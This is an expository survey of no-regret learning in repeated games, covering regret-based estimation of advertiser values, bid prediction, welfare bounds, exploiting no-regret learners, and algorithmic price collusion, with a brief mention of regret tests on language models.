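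Suppose an advertiser keeps switching between two bids and gets 10 clicks an hour for $10. Always making the low bid would have brought 8 clicks for $5, and always making the high bid 12 clicks for $14. Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser in dollars, and ε the most regret we allow in dollars an hour. Comparing with the low bid gives v ≥ 2.5 − ε/2, and comparing with the high bid gives v ≤ 2 + ε/2. Both can hold only if ε is at least 0.5, and when ε is 0.5, v must be $2.25. If we allow a regret of $1 an hour, v can be anything from $2 to $2.50. The pairs of v and ε that satisfy both conditions form a wedge that starts at a single point and widens as ε grows.

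Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of Bing data from nine advertising accounts in the same industry that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For each listing (an individual ad with its own bid), they picked the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. This share was practically zero or negative for almost 30% of an account's listings. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that these advertisers were still learning. Average bids were around 60% of the estimated values.

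The method needs only slightly more data than one that assumes equilibrium, at least in the worst-case comparison. But it chooses the value that makes an advertiser's regret smallest, so the reported regrets are lower bounds. Nobody at Bing knew the true values, so the study couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

### Tests with known values

Experimenters can assign the missing values in a laboratory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) reports an experiment with 120 subjects in groups of five. Each group played 1,500 simulated ad auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly gave each player a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half the groups used the generalised second-price rule and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding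 one's true value is always optimal.

Players changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule. Their regret fell over time, but in the second half players in each experimental condition still lost 10% to 20% on average compared with the best fixed bids. Players with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest lost more than half of what they could have earned. Values were assigned at random, so the gap wasn't due to ability. Nisan and Noti think that low-value players kept trying to win a better place on the page when they would have done best by accepting a poor one. Their losses were less striking in coins, because they had little to earn.

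In the second-price auctions, the typical error of the low-regret estimates was 25.5% of the true value, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Under the VCG rule, the estimates were no better than the average of a player's bids. The weaker assumption of low regret therefore didn't make the estimates less accurate, but it didn't improve them much either.

Part of the problem is that the method uses only the value with the least regret. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) instead weight every possible value in proportion to exp(−λ × regret). Their example comes from an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which the row player chooses up or down. Up pays x if the column player chooses left and nothing otherwise, while down pays 9 against left and 10 against right. Here is how often each pair of actions occurred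 in one session.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| up | 7% | 4% |
| down | 61% | 28% |

If the players were at equilibrium, up and down would earn the same against a column player who chooses left 68% of the time, which implies that the unknown payoff x is about 13.7. Among whole numbers, x = 13 gives the least regret, 0.12 per round. Regret rises much faster above 13 than below it. It is about 0.33 at x = 10 and about 2.1 at x = 17, so a lower value is more plausible than a higher one. With λ = 3, the weighted average of x is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

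Nisan and Noti then hid each of the eight payoffs in turn in 108 sessions of 200 rounds, covering twelve games with two actions per player. The typical error was 3.41 with the equilibrium method, 3.25 with the least-regret method and 2.29 with the weighted average. In two-by-two games, the least-regret and equilibrium estimates are identical if x can be any number, so the improvement comes from allowing for imperfect learning. In the ad auctions, the weighted average's errors were about a third smaller than those of the least-regret method.

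Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, ran the same test with four models of imperfect but settled behaviour. One was the logit equilibrium, where smooth fictitious play comes to rest. In another, players best-respond to a small sample of the opponent's past actions, and a sample of 12 had fitted Selten and Chmura's data best. All four models beat Nash equilibrium and came close to the true payoff more often than weighted regret did. But they made some very large errors, so weighted regret had the smallest average squared error.

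### Predicting what bidders will do next

The assumption of low regret narrows down an advertiser's value, but predicting its next bid also requires a learning rule. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data on thousands of bidders for 13 keywords, including estimates of the clicks and costs that other bids would have brought. They first estimated each bidder's value using weighted regret and then fitted the step size of several learning rules.

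The main rule, online gradient descent, raises the bid if a slightly higher one would have earned more in the last hour and lowers it if a slightly lower one would have, in proportion to the difference in earnings. It is a no-regret rule when payoffs curve downwards in the bid, and the researchers chose their payoff curves to have this shape. They compared it with best-responding to the last hour, as Cournot's owners would, and with follow the leader, which is one player's side of fictitious play. A regularised version of follow the leader, related to multiplicative weights, penalises large bids and gives recent hours more weight. The table shows the average percentage error when predicting a whole series of bids without seeing any of them. The test periods differ in length, so only errors in the same column are comparable.

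| Method | Stable market | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using past bids only | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Online gradient descent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Regularised follow the leader | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Follow the leader | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

In the stable market, a statistical method that used no payoff information predicted bids best. Many bidders change their bids only a little, so any rule that moves in small steps has an advantage there, whether or not the bidder is learning. The shift is the more informative test. Noti and Syrgkanis fitted the models to night-time bids and then predicted bids on days when bids were clearly higher. Gradient descent did best, and the methods that used only past bids did worse. Follow the leader did almost as well, so this test gives little evidence about which learning rule bidders use.

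Part of the advantage also came from the learning rules' use of recent clicks and costs. A neural network given the same data performed almost as well as gradient descent. Still, assuming that bidders react to payoffs helped where past behaviour was a poor guide.

The payoffs an analyst assumes may need correcting. When Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that bidders also care about how visible their ad is, the error in the stable market fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of bidders. A bidder who pays for visibility will seem to have regret if the analyst counts only clicks. High measured regret can therefore mean that the player learns badly or that the analyst has the wrong payoffs.

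### Language models

Researchers have begun to measure the regret of language models directly, since they can set the payoffs and repeat a game as often as they like. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2025), Park, Liu, Ozdaglar and Zhang described past payoffs in words to models such as GPT-4 and asked for a mixed strategy for the next round. Average regret usually fell over time, both in single-player tests and when models played each other, and was often no higher than that of standard no-regret rules. But GPT-4 failed to keep regret low on some simple payoff sequences, so good results on ordinary sequences don't guarantee low regret against every opponent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may not share this weakness. Later in 2025, Park, Ozdaglar and colleagues reported in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* that models improve if they generate many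 runs of play and then train on their own lowest-regret ones.

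## Why model an opponent as a no-regret learner?

Anyone who wants to predict how an opponent will play, or how well a market will work, has to assume something about the players. Economists have traditionally assumed Nash equilibrium. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) proposes assuming only that each player's average regret is small.

### The argument and what it rests on

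1. We often have no good reason to expect players to find a Nash equilibrium, or to stay at one.
2. Players can keep their regret small with simple rules that use only their own payoffs.
3. Players who are at equilibrium, or who best-respond to what the others are currently doing, have no regret either, so the assumption covers them too.
4. An analyst who knows a player's payoffs can calculate the player's regret from the record of play.

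People doubt that players reach equilibrium partly because computing one can be hard, but that is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to zero-sum games. Even in simple situations, though, playing an equilibrium can take careful calculation. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half their value at equilibrium. If one bidder's value can go as high as 2, the formulas involve square roots, and at a value of 1 the weaker bidder bids 0.67 and the stronger one 0.43. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, doubt that bidders prepare this carefully when each auction is worth little. Blum and colleagues add that players who do reach an equilibrium may not want to keep it stable, because some may prefer a different one.

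The simple no-regret rules from earlier sections need many rounds to guarantee low regret. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs from −1 to 1, multiplicative weights guarantees an average regret of at most 0.015 over 10,000 rounds. Over ten rounds the bound is 0.47, which rules out very little. The opponents can change from round to round, however. In *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) draw the participants at random from several populations in every round and show that no-regret play still approaches a version of coarse correlated equilibrium.

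The existence of a good rule doesn't show that people use it. Blum and colleagues argue that we should expect selfish players with high regret to switch to a low-regret strategy, because they could do better with it. They make this argument for games with many players, where one player's actions hardly affect what the others do. It is much weaker for two players who watch each other closely.

Hartline describes the no-regret condition as "in a sense a lower bound on rationality". It is weak enough to permit odd behaviour, such as the two friends paying a pointless café fee forever. Even so, people do not always meet it. In Nisan and Noti's laboratory auctions, players with high values came fairly close to meeting it, but players with low values did not.

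### What follows in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a no-regret player's average payoff in the long run is at least the value of the game, as an earlier section showed, so assuming that an opponent has no regret limits what anyone can win from them. If a rock-paper-scissors player uses multiplicative weights with the best step size for 10,000 rounds, nobody playing against them can expect their wins to exceed their losses by more than about 148.

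### Limits on lost welfare

The price of anarchy measures what a group loses because its members act selfishly. It is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When the players are no-regret learners who need not reach a Nash equilibrium, Blum and colleagues call the ratio the price of total anarchy.

Suppose three drivers use a network of six roads, and the time in minutes that a road takes equals the number of cars on it. Each driver has a short route, made up of a major road and a minor road that are on no other driver's short route. Each can also take a long route, made up of the other two drivers' major roads and the next driver's minor road, where the first driver follows the third. If everyone takes the short route, each trip takes 2 minutes, for a total of 6. If everyone takes the long route, every major road has two cars and every minor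 road has one, so each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes, for a total of 15. A driver who alone switched to the short route would join two cars on the major road and one on the minor road, and would still need 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, with a total travel time 2.5 times the lowest possible.

Blum and colleagues prove that no-regret drivers never do worse than this ratio on average, in any network where delays grow linearly with traffic. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains why the bound for equilibrium carries over. Let C_i(s) be player i's cost when the players' choices are s, C(s) the sum of these costs, and s\* the choices with the lowest total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any choices s,

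sum over i of C_i(s\*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s\*) + μ C(s),

where (s\*_i, s_−i) means that player i alone switches to their part of s\*. Now let s_1, …, s_T be the choices in T rounds, and r the sum of the players' average regrets. Then

average of C(s_t) ≤ sum over i of the average of C_i(s\*_i, s_t,−i) + r

≤ λ C(s\*) + μ × (average of C(s_t)) + r.

The first line uses the definition of regret, since s\*_i is one of the fixed actions that player i's regret takes into account. The second uses smoothness in each round. Rearranging gives

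average of C(s_t) ≤ [λ C(s\*) + r] / (1 − μ).

In the road network, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. Suppose a road has z cars now and y cars under s\*. Each of the y drivers, switching alone, would find at most z + 1 cars on it, including their own, so together they would spend at most y(z + 1) minutes there. For whole numbers y and z, this is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², where y² is the total time drivers spend on the road under s\* and z² is the total time they spend on it now. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) is therefore (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5. If each of the three drivers has an average regret of 0.1 minutes, the bound rises from 15 minutes to 15.45.

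The players don't need to know s\*, and the proof doesn't depend on which rules they use or whether their play settles, but it does require the game to be smooth. Roughgarden gives the example of networks in which each member chooses which links to build. If a single change can disconnect the network and make everyone's cost infinite, no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition, although bounds for equilibrium exist.

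A similar argument works for repeated first-price auctions. Let v be the highest value any bidder has for the item. If the bidder with that value always bid v/2, they would either win and gain v/2, or lose because the price was at least v/2. Either way they would earn at least v/2 minus the actual price, so a bidder with no regret earns at least v/2 minus the average price. The seller receives the price, and the other bidders don't lose money on average, since they could have bid zero. The bidders and the seller together therefore get at least v/2 on average, which is half the most any allocation could produce. Comparing with a suitable random bid instead of v/2 raises the guarantee from half to 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

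The 63% guarantee also holds when sellers auction many items at the same time, provided that winning more items never increases the value a bidder gets from an extra one. When first-price auctions are held one after another and each bidder benefits only from the best item they win, the method in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) gives a guarantee of about 32%.

Some guarantees hold even if the other players behave arbitrarily. Blum and colleagues study a game in which souvenir sellers choose each day where to put their stands, and each tourist buys at the first stand they reach. With 100 tourists and five sellers, a seller with no regret sells at least 12.5 souvenirs a day on average, whatever the other four do. Without this seller, the other four would sell 25 each on average, and a seller who copied the location of one of them at random would sell at least half that. Blum and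 colleagues show that some fixed location does as well as this copying over the whole period.

The welfare results are weaker when the group cares about something other than the sum of the players' costs, such as the largest single cost. Suppose 100 jobs choose among 100 computers, and each job's cost is the number of jobs on its computer. Every day ten jobs share one computer and the other 90 each have one to themselves, with the places rotating evenly. A job's average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Always choosing the same computer would cost 1.99, so no job has any regret. The busiest computer still has ten jobs every day, even though the jobs could be spread one to a computer. Blum and colleagues prove that for n computers, the ratio of the busiest computer's load to the lowest possible can grow like √n under no-regret play, whereas at Nash equilibrium it grows more slowly than ln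 n.

### Opponents who react

The main objection to the assumption is that regret ignores how the other player would have reacted if the learner had played differently. In the earlier example, A plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against B, who uses tit-for-tat. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes a different measure, policy regret. It is the most A could have earned by playing one action in every round, with B reacting to that action, minus what A actually earned. Here are both measures for three ways of playing 100 rounds against tit-for-tat.

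| A's play | A earns | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| cooperate and defect in turn | 253 | 51 | 47 |
| always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Ranking the three by regret puts them in exactly the wrong order. Cooperating earns at least 1 less than defecting against the same action of B, so a player with vanishing regret can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds. Every no-regret learner therefore earns about 1 per round against tit-for-tat.

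Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that the usual benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which B responds to A's actual play while A secretly plays something else. A learner can even reduce its regret by provoking B into responses that make every alternative worse, which they call "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

Policy regret removes the flaw, but no rule can keep it small against every opponent. Suppose A has two actions and plays one of them, y, with probability at least one half in the first round. If A's first action is y, the opponent makes every later payoff 0. Otherwise every later payoff is 1. A's expected payoff is then at most about 1/2 per round, whereas always playing the other action would have given about 1. A can't learn to avoid this, because only its first action affects later payoffs, and it chooses that action before seeing anything. Its ordinary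 regret is still almost zero, since both actions have the same payoff in every later round.

The guarantee becomes possible if the opponent remembers only A's last m actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari have A repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block's average payoff as the result of a single choice. Against tit-for-tat, a 20-round block of cooperation averages 3, or 2.85 if it follows a block of defection. A block of defection averages between 1 and 1.2. A no-regret rule that chooses one action per block will therefore learn to cooperate. The blocks must get longer as the game does, and average policy regret over T rounds falls like T^(−1/3), more slowly than the T^(−1/2) of ordinary regret.

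A player may be unable to do well on both measures at once. Earning close to 3 against tit-for-tat requires cooperating almost always, which means a regret of almost 2 per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts exist, but that they disappear if both players use stable no-regret rules, whose probabilities barely change when the opponent's last few actions do. Multiplicative weights is one such rule. In the prisoner's dilemma it drifts towards defection whatever A does, so A's best reply is to defect. However, the theorem only counts reactions to the most recent rounds, over a window much shorter than √T. Over longer periods small reactions add up, and a patient player can exploit them.

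Tit-for-tat also arises in markets. Hartline reports a study by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing programs that remembered the previous round's prices learned on their own a tit-for-tat pattern that kept prices high. Anyone who assumed that these sellers had no regret would have wrongly predicted competition. Hartline and coauthors therefore propose that regulators treat a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes, which they could test from its prices. The test can miss uncompetitive pricing if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs, because a high price looks competitive for a seller with high costs.

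Clever opponents may also have reasons not to keep their regret low. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, if both players keep their swap regret low, at least one of them could earn significantly more by committing to a fixed mixed strategy.

### Choosing a model of the opponent

The choice of model can matter a great deal even in matching pennies. Suppose B has shown heads in 60% of the first 1,000 rounds, and 10,000 rounds remain. If B keeps choosing at random with a 60% chance of heads, A should always show heads and expects to win 2,000 pennies. If B switches to multiplicative weights with the best step size, A can't expect to win more than about 118, however A plays. If B is deliberately luring A into showing heads, A's safe choice is to show heads or tails with equal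 probability, which wins nothing on average.

A fixed opponent is a sensible model for a program that has stopped learning, or for a large population that doesn't notice A. Assuming a fixed opponent is dangerous when the opponent can see what A is doing. Equilibrium is a better model when play settled long ago or when the opponent has solved the game in advance. It is also the only one of these models that can give precise results for a game people play once.

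Planning for the worst case makes sense in zero-sum games, where it leads to an equilibrium strategy. In other games it can be far too pessimistic, because an opponent who wants to earn as much as possible doesn't necessarily want to hurt A. In the demand-or-yield game, a player who prepares for the worst demands a third of the time and secures an average of 2/3 per round, while two players who take turns demanding average 1.5 each.

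The no-regret model suits opponents who play often, see their results and adapt without planning far ahead, such as advertisers who adjust their bids every few hours. Against a rival who rewards and punishes A's past play, A instead needs beliefs about how the rival will respond to each course of action, as in Kalai and Lehrer's model of rational learning. Those beliefs have to include something close to the rival's actual strategy.

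## How should one play against a no-regret learner?

Suppose A wants to earn as much as possible over many rounds and knows that B is a no-regret learner. A's simplest plan is to play one mixed strategy in every round and let B learn the best response to it.

### Committing to one strategy

The most A can hope to earn this way is the Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. This is A's payoff from committing to the best possible mixed strategy when B sees it and best-responds, breaking ties in A's favour. It is never lower than A's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because A could commit to the equilibrium strategy. In this game, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

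| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bottom always pays A 1 more than top, so in the only equilibrium A plays bottom, B plays left and A earns 2. If A commits to top, B learns to play right and A earns 3. Right is a best response for B as long as A plays top at least half the time, so A could earn 3.5, the Stackelberg value, by mixing top and bottom equally.

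If A plays top exactly half the time, B is indifferent and may well play left, so A should play top a little more often. When A plays top 58% of the time, right earns B 0.16 more per round than left. If B uses multiplicative weights with the best step size for 10,000 rounds, B's expected regret is at most 59, so B plays left at most 59/0.16 ≈ 368 times in expectation. A earns 2 less in each of those rounds, which leaves A with at least 3.35 per round on average.

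Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that A can get as close as we like to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of B's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well as it whatever A plays. Otherwise A might have no way to make B strictly prefer the action that A wants.

A can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is zero-sum, where the Stackelberg value is the value of the game, or if B has only two actions. With two actions, B's swap regret is low whenever B's regret is, because the gain from swapping the actions is the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second. Low swap regret prevents A from getting more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, as the proof below shows.

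### Earning more by changing strategy

When B has three actions, A can sometimes earn much more. Deng and colleagues show this with a game that Hartline also uses. The version here has a small payoff of 0.1 in the top left cell.

| | left | mid | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that A commits to playing up with probability p. If p is below 1/2, B's best response is mid and A loses 2. If p is between 1/2 and 10/11, B plays right and A earns 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is above 10/11, B plays left and A earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

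Now let A play up for 5,000 rounds and then down for 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose B always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, starting with left.

| Rounds | A | B | A earns | B's totals at the end: left, mid, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | up | left | 0 | 500, −5,000, 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | down | left | 0 | 0, −4,500, 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | down | right | 9,000 | −4,500, 0, 0 |

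A earns 0.9 per round. If the 0.1 in the top left cell were smaller, B would stop playing left sooner and A's average would approach 1.

The plan works because mid fell so far behind in B's totals during the first half that it needs the whole second half to catch up, even though it would have earned B 1 in every round since round 5,001. Meanwhile B keeps playing right, although mid is the best response to what A is now doing. B still has no regret. It earned 500 in the first half, lost that in the next 500 rounds and earned nothing afterward, for a total of 0. Always playing mid or right would also have earned 0, and always playing left would have lost 4,500.

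A has to know when the game ends. Soon after round 10,000, mid would take the lead and A would lose 2 per round. A couldn't start again either, because left would be 4,500 behind by then and would gain only 0.1 each round A played up.

The same plan works against any mean-based learner. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this class. Over T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below the best action's total, where γ tends to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights, Exp3 and follow the leader with random bonuses are all mean-based. In the example above, if B uses multiplicative weights with the best step size, A earns almost 0.8 per round instead of 0.9, mostly because B needs several hundred rounds at the start to learn to prefer left over right.

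If B is a mean-based learner, we can think of B's totals as the coordinates of a point. Each of A's actions moves the point in a certain direction, and the region the point is in determines B's next action. Deng and colleagues prove that A's best plan is the most profitable path through these regions, but they leave open how to find it.

Brown and colleagues ask what A could earn against the most exploitable no-regret learner. The answer is the value of a linear program that maximises A's payoff over all joint distributions of play in which B has no regret. In the example, this is 1.05 per round, with up against left in 10/21 of rounds and down against right in the rest. Perhaps only a specially built learner would let A earn that much. In some games, the best distribution for A has B playing dominated actions, which a mean-based learner soon abandons.

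### Why low swap regret protects the learner

A learner with no swap regret can't be manipulated in this way. We can group the rounds by the action that B played. Over the rounds where B played right, for example, A used some mixture of up and down. If B has no swap regret, right must be a best response to that mixture, because otherwise B would have gained by switching to another action in those rounds. A's average payoff in those rounds is then at most the Stackelberg value, by definition. The same bound holds for B's other actions, and therefore for A's overall average.

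In the example, B's swap regret is 0.45 per round, since playing mid every time it played right would have earned it 4,500 more. Hartline explains how a learner with low swap regret escapes. When B switches to right, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it chooses right. Mid earns 1 per round in that record from the start, so B soon moves to mid and A begins to lose.

The protection can take a long time to become effective. Hartline shows that if B's average swap regret is r, A earns at most the Stackelberg value plus C × r per round, where C depends on the game and can be very large. Suppose A earns 1 when A plays up and B plays left, B earns 0.01 when A plays up and B plays right, and all other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0. But if A always plays up and B always plays left, A earns 1 per round and B's average swap regret is only 0.01. With Blum and Mansour's method,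 the bound on swap regret takes about 55,000 rounds to fall to that level.

### Selling to a learner

Research on manipulating learners began with pricing. Suppose a buyer wants one item per round, worth either 1 or 1/2 to the buyer with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. A fixed price of 1/2 always sells, and a price of 1 sells half the time, so either earns the seller 1/2 per round on average, while the item is worth 3/4 on average.

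Braverman and colleagues show that a seller can collect almost all of this 3/4 from a mean-based buyer. During the first half of the game, the seller gives the item away for free in return for a particular bid, so the buyer gains 1/2 from this bid in each round when the item is worth 1/2. In the second half, the seller charges 1 for the same bid. The buyer now loses 1/2 each time the item is worth 1/2, but keeps making the bid because its total gain is still positive. By the end, that gain is gone and the buyer has paid an average of 1/2 in these rounds, the item's full worth. To collect more when the item is worth 1, the seller offers further bids whose cheap and expensive periods are timed differently.

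*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to any number of mean-based buyers. With several buyers, the seller must also find out who values the item most in each round, and does this by designing the auction so that a buyer chooses a different bid for each possible value.

### What the leader has to know

These results assume that A faces one learner whose payoffs A knows. With several learners, A may not secure the Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 if they play top and left or bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. A has only one action, and earns 1 when the learners play top and right, loses 1 when they play bottom and left, and gets 0 otherwise. A's expected payoff is 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But the learners may cycle through top and left, bottom and right,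 and bottom and left. Each then earns 2/3 per round and has no regret, including swap regret, while A loses 1/3 per round. D'Andrea proves that if the learners have low swap regret, A can secure a smaller amount, which is what A would get by committing to a strategy if the learners responded with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for A.

Low swap regret may also be too weak to protect a learner with private information, such as a buyer who alone knows what an item is worth. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* and propose a stronger condition, polytope swap regret.

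If A doesn't know B's payoffs, A has to find the commitment strategy by trying different mixtures and watching how B responds. This can be very slow because B responds to the whole record, so each trial may have to last about as long as all earlier rounds together before B's totals reflect the new mixture. The total then doubles with each trial, and twenty trials would take about a million rounds. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds A needs grows exponentially with the number of A's actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any learner with no swap regret. Learners who forget quickly, such as those who use online gradient descent, are also easier to learn about. So the learner who is easiest to manipulate when A knows the game can be the hardest to learn about.

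B may also mislead A deliberately. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner who acts as if it had different payoffs and punishes A for playing the commitment strategy. The learner still keeps its swap regret low, and A may abandon the strategy even after receiving correct advice about it. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that no method can steer every no-regret learner with unknown payoffs to the Stackelberg outcome. They also give methods that work if A knows more about the learner's rule.

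### The difficulty of planning

Even if A knows both players' payoffs and B's exact rule, finding the best plan can be computationally hard. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, consider games whose number of actions grows like a small power of T. They prove that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for planning against multiplicative weights falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round in some games. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game.

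Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this to every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, and show that letting A use mixed strategies doesn't help. They start from a network in which it is hard to find a large set of points with no links between them. In their game, A has to spend rounds preparing a point before earning anything from it. If A prepares two linked points, one of B's other actions becomes attractive to B and limits A's earnings. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal such a set.

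In zero-sum games, A can best-respond to B's current probabilities in each round, which always earns at least the value of the game. B's regret limits how much more any plan can win, so this simple method is close to the best possible.

The hardness results concern large games. In a game with a few actions, like the example above, A can often find a profitable plan by hand, and the plan doesn't have to be optimal to beat the Stackelberg value.

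### Which rule should the learner use?

So far, B's rule has been fixed. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) let B choose a rule without knowing the opponent's payoffs, and the opponent then finds the best plan against it. They call a rule Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well against every possible opponent and much better against some.

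They describe a rule by its menu, the set of long-run joint distributions of play that an opponent can bring about. B's choice of rule determines the menu, and the opponent picks the distribution that gives them the highest payoff. All rules with no swap regret have the same menu, although they work very differently. Every no-regret rule's menu contains this shared menu. In the example above, multiplicative weights adds a distribution in which A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.

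That item gives B the lowest payoff a no-regret learner can get in this game. Offering it can only hurt B, because without it the opponent would choose something that gives B at least as much. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues generalise this into a test and prove it for no-regret rules whose menus have finitely many corners. Such a rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst items for B are the same as those on the menu shared by all rules with no swap regret. Every rule with no swap regret is therefore Pareto-optimal, but in some games multiplicative weights and related regularised rules are not.

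Low swap regret is still not the best choice against every opponent. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules, and B may gain by adding items that both sides like. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract problems in which both the learner and the opponent earn more if the learner can be manipulated. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies which rule to choose when B has a probability distribution over the opponent's payoffs. If B knows nothing about the opponent, low swap regret is a sensible default, though Blum and Mansour's method can need many more rounds than multiplicative weights when B has many actions.

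### Pricing algorithms and collusion

The same ideas help explain when pricing programs keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Suppose two sellers with no costs choose prices up to 1, one buyer per round buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if they tie. Each seller wants to undercut the other, so in equilibrium both prices are close to zero.

Sellers with no regret can still keep prices high. Suppose two sellers always charge the same price as each other, and that price varies from round to round. For every p between 1/e ≈ 0.37 and 1, it is at least p in a share 1/(e × p) of rounds. The average price is then 2/e ≈ 0.74, and each seller earns 0.37 per round. A seller who always charged p would make a sale only when the other's price was higher, and so would earn at most p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e, which is the same amount. Neither seller has any regret.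 But their swap regret is high, because either could almost double their earnings by charging slightly less than the other in every round.

In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that no-regret sellers can sustain high prices in this way whenever demand doesn't rise with price. With two sellers, prices fall almost to cost if both have no swap regret but can stay high if only one does. With three or more, two sellers with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down. In their calculations, the profits from no-regret play become negligible with more than five sellers.

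As with the two friends paying the pointless café fee, the no-regret condition allows this outcome, but the familiar rules don't lead to it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) studies sellers who rarely charge a price if some other price would have earned more in almost every past round. Sellers who use fictitious play, multiplicative weights or any rule with no swap regret behave this way. In the paper's market, the cheaper seller gets a larger share of buyers but not all of them. Repeatedly eliminating dominated prices in this market leaves only those close to the competitive price, so these sellers end up charging close to it.

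Calvano and colleagues' programs, which captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, used Q-learning. This rule values an action by its immediate payoff plus expected future payoffs. It can therefore learn that a price cut leads to a period of low prices, and avoid cutting even when a cut would raise immediate profit. However, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that standard learning algorithms often reach the competitive price when the sellers' goods are identical.

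*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices stay high if one seller uses any no-regret rule and the other chooses a reasonably good plan against it. In the market above, suppose the second seller draws a price each round from the distribution we just used, regardless of what the learner does. Every fixed price between 0.37 and 1 now earns the learner about 0.37, and a tiny change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best. The learner settles on that price and makes a sale when the other seller draws the top price, which happens with probability 1/e. The other seller wins the remaining rounds at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37, and buyers pay 0.74 on average.

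Here the planner uses a commitment strategy, and the learner's low swap regret doesn't prevent this. The learner also benefits, so it has little reason to switch to a different learning rule. Many economists hold that collusion requires a threat to punish price cuts, but the second seller makes no such threat because it never reacts to its rival's prices.

Sellers can also profit before prices reach equilibrium. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) studies simple rules that always end at the competitive price. It finds that sellers can still gain by choosing how fast their programs learn, because prices stay high along the way. A regulator who checks only final prices would miss these gains.

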